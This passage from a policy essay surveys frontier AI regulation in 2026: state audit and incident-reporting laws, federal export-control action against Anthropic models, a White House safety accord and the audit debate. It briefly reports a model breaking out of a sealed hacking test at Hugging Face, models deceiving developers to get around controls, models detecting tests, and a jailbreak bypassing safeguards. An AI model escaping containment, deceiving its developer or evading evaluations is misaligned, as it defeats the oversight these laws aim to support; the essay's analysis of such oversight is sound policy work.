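- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- send the same office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their assessments, but a developer that involved none only has to say so.

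New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is very similar. It takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed up to $10 million and $30 million.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York initially passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither New York's final act nor California's law requires a yearly outside audit. The law firm Akerman points out that both states therefore lack a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. They would depend largely on employees coming forward or on an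 accident exposing a failure to do so.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the sponsors modelled the bill on the California and New York laws, and that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to create a "de facto" national standard. OpenAI endorsed the bill and calls the approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

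The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement and share the cost of administering the law. From January 2028, they must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and disclosure, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking. The act doesn't specifically mention access to the models.

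The company chooses and pays its auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so if Anthropic wanted to use Accenture, for example, someone would have to decide whether their joint business group disqualified Accenture.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The act also gives officials access to the report on request, but only "with redactions". The company must justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing what it removed, and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. A court could probably order the company to produce the full report, but normally only the company and its auditor would see it. Readers of METR's autumn report on Anthropic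 couldn't see everything either, and making the audit compulsory doesn't solve that problem.

A more basic limit is that the company writes the framework. The act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, but doesn't set the threshold for danger. A company with lax thresholds could pass its audit every year, while one that promised more than it could deliver would fail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other dangerous industries. The Illinois auditor doesn't have to compare the framework with outside criteria like these.

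The fines are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer might save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. Bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine would.

### What counts as an incident

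Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition of an incident covers theft or loss of control of a model if someone is hurt, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

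OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this definition. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion. The case for reporting it would depend on the last category, and on whether breaking out of a sealed test counts as deceiving the developer. The act exempts deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, so the exemption might not apply. The act is intended to warn the state about loss of control, so it should probably be clearer about whether developers must report the best-known example of it.

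The act is more useful for models that the public can't see. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They don't have to report capability scores or the pace of their research. But if AI agents greatly sped up a company's research, the company could hardly assess the agents' risks properly without considering that speedup.

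The timetable is slow compared with AI progress. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the best models' time horizons would grow about 12-fold between December 2026 and January 2028, before the first compulsory audit began.

### Other proposals in the states

Another Illinois proposal, Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would require developers to publish a plan covering both frontier safety and child protection. It also includes outside audits of large frontier developers. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy one of its duties by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. This would spare companies duplicate work, but Illinois would have little say over changes to the EU rules.

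Some campaigners prefer independent verification organisations, private bodies that a state would license to certify AI systems. California's bill on certifying AI takes this approach and would give certified companies a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Illinois offers no such reward, so it has to rely on penalties to make companies cooperate. Under its act, the new duties don't relieve anyone of other legal obligations or limit anyone's existing remedies, so a developer with a clean audit can still be liable for the harm it causes.

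### Who writes the detail

The Illinois act leaves much to private standards without naming any. Developers must describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet agreed on detailed ones for frontier AI. Whoever writes them will considerably influence what the audit means.

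The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develops AI standards in a joint committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO's members are national standards bodies, which vote on drafts and pay subscriptions that fund it along with sales of standards. Its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that a company has the required procedures, but not that any particular model is safe. CEN and CENELEC work in much the same way, with European national bodies as members and some funding from the EU. In all these organisations, experts whose employers can afford to pay for their time do much of the drafting.

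A US project fits the state laws more closely. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced that INCITS, an accredited American standards developer, would write a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. INCITS relies on fees from its member organisations, but invited government, universities and civil society to contribute. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, has publicly supported the project. Once finished, the framework could become the national standard that developers have to address under Illinois law, and so shape the commitments that their auditors check.

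The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June, aims to turn general standards into criteria that an assessor can check. It sits under the Linux Foundation's legal umbrella, and its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Meta. Other members are Nemko, a testing company, and Armilla AI, which hopes that shared criteria will let insurers price AI risk.

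Appia's specifications will come in modules. For a hospital diagnostic tool built on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would show that the model meets the relevant modules, and the toolmaker could reuse that evidence and assess only what it had added. This would save a lot of repeated work, but a mistake in the first assessment would spread to every product that relied on it.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that the company helped found Appia and takes part in the ISO and IEC committee. It makes sense for the few companies that know how frontier models work to help write these standards. But OpenAI has endorsed the Illinois law, joined the bodies that could fill in its details and signed the European Code, while most of the civil society groups that might disagree can't afford to send people to every committee. Legislators could reduce this imbalance by paying independent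 experts to attend.

### Disclosure, testing and audit compared

| Law | Disclosure | Testing | Outside audit | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly to the regulator, with some public summaries | Required; Code signatories must also use outside evaluators, with two exceptions | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August; the Commission has sent requests for information |
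| California SB 53 | Public framework and risk summaries; incidents go to the state | As the company's own framework provides | No | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | As the company's own framework provides | No | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | As the company's own framework provides | Yes, every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts in January 2027 |

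## Federal policy in the United States

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the Illinois or European laws, and the Trump administration says it does not want to license AI models. But in the summer of 2026, the administration took one company's best models off the market and decided when another company could launch its own. It used an executive order, an export-control letter and a request to OpenAI, none of which required a new law.

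### The June executive order

The testing programme comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other agencies. The second was a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government's access comes before the release to those partners, so the public might wait more than 30 days.

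An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Companies had wanted 14 days. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that David Sacks called the president to warn that the order would slow innovation, shortly before the White House dropped its first plan to sign it.

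Classified benchmarks have an advantage because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. But outsiders can't check the benchmarks for errors or find out whether the best models have saturated them. The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so the order would not apply to a model that was superb at AI research but mediocre at hacking. The order therefore gives the government no measure of the pace of AI progress.

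The order doesn't mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that had been testing models for the government. Commerce has only a consulting role, through the director of its standards institute. CAISI has relied on developers to volunteer their models, and it can't block a release. The NSA is better placed than CAISI to judge cyberweapons but much less likely to publish its findings.

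OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all welcomed the order. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous systems. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, by contrast, warned in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* that an opaque process would let an administration delay a model for political reasons while citing security.

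Section 3(c) of the order is the government's clearest denial that it wants licensing. It says the section cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the president could not have created such a requirement without a statute anyway. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the same section nevertheless creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

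### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a law that does allow compulsion. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It had also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 pm on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

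The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reconstructs the likely legal basis. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

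The theory has an obvious gap, because a customer who sends Fable a question receives text, not the model. Rozenshtein thinks the export rules best fit the model's parameters, which never leave Anthropic's servers. Some answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review also calls the rules a strained fit, and notes that the Trump administration had itself rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put model parameters on the control list.

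The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaw was narrow, and that recalling models on such grounds would stop almost every new release in the industry.

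The public evidence favors Anthropic in this dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named models that anyone can use, so a critic could have quickly refuted any false results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government may have reasonably feared that someone would extend the technique to more harmful tasks, but it gave Anthropic only verbal evidence.

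Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access to Fable the next day.

The settlement left Anthropic with obligations of uncertain scope. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed three promises by the company: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these promises. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no notice, hearing or appeal.

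As a result of the episode, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic's proposal scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, since other public models could do the same things. An agreed scale would at least have let the two sides debate the technique using the same criteria.

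### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

OpenAI was the next company affected. On June 26 it announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners, that the government had to approve each one, and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI's own announcement was milder, saying that it had limited the preview at the government's request and had shared the partners' participation with officials. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

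Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that this amounts to licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that no single step created a licence but that together they did, because the government now sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to a request, but did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The right has made the same charge. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an analyst claims to have predicted, when Trump signed the June order, that it would work as involuntary preapproval.

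By August the framework was reportedly finished, but the White House refused to publish it. Five Democratic senators wrote on August 3 to demand answers. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare, listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would end outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

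Conner is right that the programme was not voluntary in any ordinary sense, although section 3(c) says it was, because a company that refuses a request risks losing its best product overnight. But "licensing" may be too generous a term, since a licensing law normally tells companies what they must show and treats similar products alike. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains that the government took no similar action against GPT-5.5, although the same jailbreak worked on it. Officials had also been fighting Anthropic for months over a Pentagon blacklisting, so a political motive is hard to rule out.

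Few of these critics object to all government review. Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls review before release reasonable in principle and suggests export controls as a precedent. For decades, the government published the encryption strength or processor speed at which those controls applied but kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review and keep the test questions classified.

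### The White House accord

The administration next obtained a set of promises from the companies. At a White House lunch on September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the name Trump now prefers for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which also trains large models, is not on the list.

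The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text. Each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to check the same thing;
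- an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The third commitment was a real change for this administration. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) explains that officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Zuckerberg, who had argued that companies already have enough reason to be careful, called the accord a significant positive step.

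The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, praised the companies for policing themselves. Days later he created a task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to deal with the industry. The task force met the signatories on December 3 and obtained the dates the accord had lacked. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold the first board review.

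Under this timetable, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they are meant to check. The companies also write those standards, so an auditor could find that a company's controls work as intended even if they are weak. Illinois's compulsory audit has the same flaw, but it produces a public summary. The accord's four commitments don't specify what the auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the report, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

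Still, dated promises are easier to check than undated ones. On January 1, each company will either have hired an auditor or not.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Those promises may have more legal effect than the White House intended, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deceptive. It can also act against unfair business practices.

The commission is already testing how far these powers reach. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force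 the company to change how it designs its models.

Unlike METR and CAISI, the FTC can subpoena documents that a company doesn't want to share. Deception would probably be easier for it to prove than unfairness, because it can compare what a company said about its safeguards with the company's records. To prove unfairness, the FTC generally has to show substantial harm to consumers that they couldn't reasonably avoid, but the main victim of the Hugging Face break-in was another AI company. Neither theory would let the commission set a safety threshold for the whole industry or limit the pace of research.

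Its independence is also open to question. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the accord's deadlines. He can therefore both investigate Anthropic and bargain with it over voluntary commitments, which makes them harder to refuse.

### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can replace these improvised powers with an established procedure. The main proposals differ in how much they would rely on outside evaluators and who could stop a model.

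The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is closest to the Illinois approach. De Mooy describes it as an attempt to fill the accountability gap left by the June order, through mandatory transparency, independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. Conner calls two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to deal with dangerous models and the government's power over them, but thinks Congress has much more to do. Conner also believes that any restriction on a model should be open to challenge in court, and that Congress should perhaps be able to override it.

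Anthropic has wanted a federal power to block models since before the government used one against it. In an essay on AI policy in June, days before the export-control letter, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessment had found unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Under this plan, the government would act on an evaluator's finding. In the Fable case, the government acted on a report from one company's researchers, and CAISI's favourable verdict came to light afterwards.

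Anthropic later circulated a more cautious bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

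The court test would have protected Fable, since a bypass that gave users nothing beyond what older models offered could hardly count as an imminent catastrophe. But it would also make it very hard to act on the danger that Amodei's September essay described. If AI is steadily speeding up AI research, that danger could grow without any single model posing an imminent risk, and by the time one did, the company might have been using it internally for months. Leaving evaluators unlicensed avoids a government veto over who may criticise a company, which matters under an administration that distrusts many evaluators, but it would also let a company pick a lenient evaluator.

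The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A single national rule would spare companies from meeting several sets of state requirements, but if the final version overrode Illinois's law, it could remove the country's only mandatory audit of frontier developers before the first audit took place.

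The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It comes closest to the moratorium David Krueger has called for. The magazine Reason objected, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), that the act would make existing systems illegal.

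A ban would still require evaluation, because somebody would have to test whether a model had the forbidden traits, and wrongly banning or wrongly clearing a model would have serious consequences. The narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which Casar called a priority for the next Congress, would require evaluation too. AI already writes most of the code at several frontier companies, so Congress would have to define how much AI help is too much. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's private data, could only roughly estimate that help.

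## The case for and against making audits a legal duty

The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make outside audits compulsory for large AI developers nationwide. California may go further. In November, experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state license auditors, require independent tests throughout a model's development and give itself the power to shut down dangerous models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations are not binding unless the legislature adopts them.

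The argument for a legal duty has four premises:

1. Serious risk depends on capabilities, and on a pace of progress, that outsiders cannot see.
2. Companies will not reveal enough unless the law obliges them to.
3. Auditors can measure well enough for their results to guide decisions.
4. A legal duty would do more good than harm.

### Can outsiders see enough already?

Some opponents would rather regulate what people do with AI than the models themselves. Fraud and hacking are already illegal, and their victims can complain. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as a key debate. But the Hugging Face break-in involved no customer. It happened while OpenAI was testing its own models, including a prototype it never meant to release.

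Outsiders can also test a model once it is public, and they rarely wait long for its release. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, write that AI companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release. The faster progress is, the further behind this delay leaves outsiders. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a four-month delay leaves them about five points behind, and at twice that pace, more than nine. The first premise is therefore stronger for pace than for capability, because outsiders can eventually test what a released model does but can't see how quickly the next one is coming.

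### Would companies tell enough anyway?

The best evidence against the second premise is how much companies disclosed in late 2026. OpenAI published its pretraining losses, though it acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve, and it gave METR's researchers employee-level access.

But a company can stop volunteering information whenever it likes. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses all three leading developers of weakening or sidestepping their safety promises over the past two years. ARI is campaigning for a federal law, so it has reason to stress the failures, but OpenAI did offer its evaluators less access than Altman had promised. A legal duty that covered every company would also stop those that withhold information from gaining an advantage over those that share it.

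Disclosure is also not much use if nobody can check it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, gives an example in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model under California's disclosure law, people argued online about whether it had followed its own safety policy, and no institution could settle the question. Ball compares disclosure without verification to requiring Walmart to publish accounts that nobody audits.

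In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues only partly accept the second premise. They would require companies to disclose how they manage risk, but not the technical trends behind their progress. An audit could fill some of that gap, because a company can show an auditor figures that it would not publish.

### Can auditors measure well enough?

Evaluation is an immature science, and a law passed now could lock in poor tests. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further as models get better at detecting tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Ball doubts that officials could write standards that improve on what companies already do, and thinks trying would probably make safety worse.

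Under the FRONTIER Act, explains Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the approach, the government would license independent verification organisations. They would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, if the company followed it, would reduce catastrophic risk enough. Because the Act does not write the tests into law, Congress would not be stuck with an outdated benchmark, but the assessors would still have to rely on today's tests.

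How accurate a measurement has to be depends on its use. Auditors can already check whether a company kept its promises, which is the kind of audit Ball wants. They can also measure the pace of progress roughly. METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, is narrow enough for a government to conclude that progress has probably sped up, but far too wide to justify fining a company for exceeding a limit of 2 times that rate. Auditors cannot yet certify that a frontier model is safe, so they would have to guess if a law required it.

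Auditors are also scarce. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, adds that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

The shortage is a good reason to start with a few companies and allow time to hire. If each of the six signatories of the White House accord needed 30 auditors, five times METR's present team at Anthropic, the total would be 180 people. That is a lot for this field but very few for an accounting firm. A legal duty would also give evaluators a steady income and a reason to train more staff. If the law covered hundreds of developers from the start, people who don't understand the models would probably carry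 out hurried audits.

### Would a duty do more good than harm?

Fist and colleagues propose five tests for a rule that nobody would much regret if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. The rule should apply only to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, hardly slow the spread of existing AI, cost little, not put cautious developers at a disadvantage, and not create a regulator that would be easy to misuse.

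An audit duty would cost the largest developers little relative to their revenue. Ball puts the average fee for a financial audit at under 0.10% of a public company's revenue. At that rate, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay up to $20 million a year. Brundage and colleagues think even a high-assurance AI audit would cost less than that. The duty would also help cautious developers, who now pay for outside scrutiny voluntarily, by requiring their large competitors to pay for it too.

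Government misuse of regulatory power is a bigger worry since the government withdrew Fable. An audit produces information, whereas the shutdown power proposed in California would let officials halt a model before a court reviews the order. Legislators can adopt either without the other. An audit law alone is harder to abuse, but it gives officials less power to act if an auditor finds something alarming.

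The opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, points out that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act. Its main warning is that if only a few organisations are licensed as assessors, a new developer could run out of money while waiting for one. The bill partly guards against this. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed assessor, and a government watchdog would check every year whether there were enough assessors. The risk to small start-ups is therefore slight. A delay could still hurt a challenger that has just crossed those thresholds, so the law should let it keep operating while it waits.

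An audit can reassure the public without making AI safer. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that auditors competing for clients will do the minimum the government requires, as fast and cheaply as possible. The clients may not object, because some of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that companies tend to do only what an assessment requires when they undergo it to satisfy a law, and that this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

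Voluntary audits can give false assurance too, and a company can drop them when the results are bad. A law could at least require auditors to publish what they examined, what they couldn't see and how confident they are. The California panel also proposes that auditors give their unredacted findings to regulators, who could then check whether the public summary was fair.

Auditors who depend on a company for access may avoid offending it, which is a form of capture. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law creating California's registry of AI auditors, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, telling a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships"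 with the companies.

This objection is to companies choosing their own auditors, and a law is the easiest way to stop that. The California panel suggests that officials consider assigning the auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists would have companies and governments pay into a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve auditing. But there are so few auditors that little competition would be lost, and independence seems worth more. The state could also favour auditors who have found real problems, which would preserve some incentive to do good work.

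The fourth premise therefore holds for a narrow duty on a few large companies, with auditors they don't choose, but it is much weaker for a broad certification scheme in which companies can pick who certifies them.

### Would China gain?

David Sacks argues against slowing down because he estimates that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, "so really, every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

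ChinaTalk tested this argument by examining how much of China's progress depends on America's. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk would add two months because American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. The top American companies also have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that China recovers half of that through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one.

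The analysis calls the wider advantage of following "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. Besides distilling, Chinese companies can copy proven methods and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting, rather than six or seven. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a smaller gap of three to six months, which could almost double without distillation. That estimate provides little independent confirmation because it comes from Saif Khan, who also writes for the Institute for Progress.

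In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the United States limits the inputs or methods of AI development, for example by restricting compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would eliminate a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. The simple model of pace gives a similar result. Cutting capability research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute would shorten the lead by four or five months, from seven to nine months down to two to five. A second cut of the same size would probably eliminate the rest, unless China also slowed down because it had nothing to copy.

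In the second scenario, companies keep improving their models but hold each one back longer for safety testing. If drafting is worth about six months and American companies delay their releases by six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. The true gap stays roughly the same and might widen, although customers comparing public models would see China catching up.

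This reasoning is sensible, but it depends on how well Chinese companies can copy American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, delaying releases would keep little from China, but the American lead should also grow towards 13 months, leaving more room to slow down. ChinaTalk doubts that the safeguards will be enough for coding, since a rival can still watch what an AI agent does and train on its working code.

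Tighter chip rules are pushing in the same direction. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting chips abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has admitted that its model training will slow. Stockpiled chips may soften the effect for the biggest companies.

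Qian thinks "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would need to be and got no clear answer. People who see China's electricity supply or its engineers as a hidden advantage can always want a bigger lead.

The objection is weak for audits because an auditor can read records and interview staff while training continues, so an audit need not delay training by even a week. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues more broadly that safety rules affect the race so little that it isn't clear which country they help. The more realistic danger is that an auditor leaks secrets. Attackers have already stolen one of METR's access keys, so any law that gives auditors more access should also pay for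 better security.

### Compute thresholds as a test case

A legal duty needs a rule about who must comply, and even a sensible measure for deciding this can quickly go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value. It acknowledges that thresholds are imperfect because most risks rise gradually.

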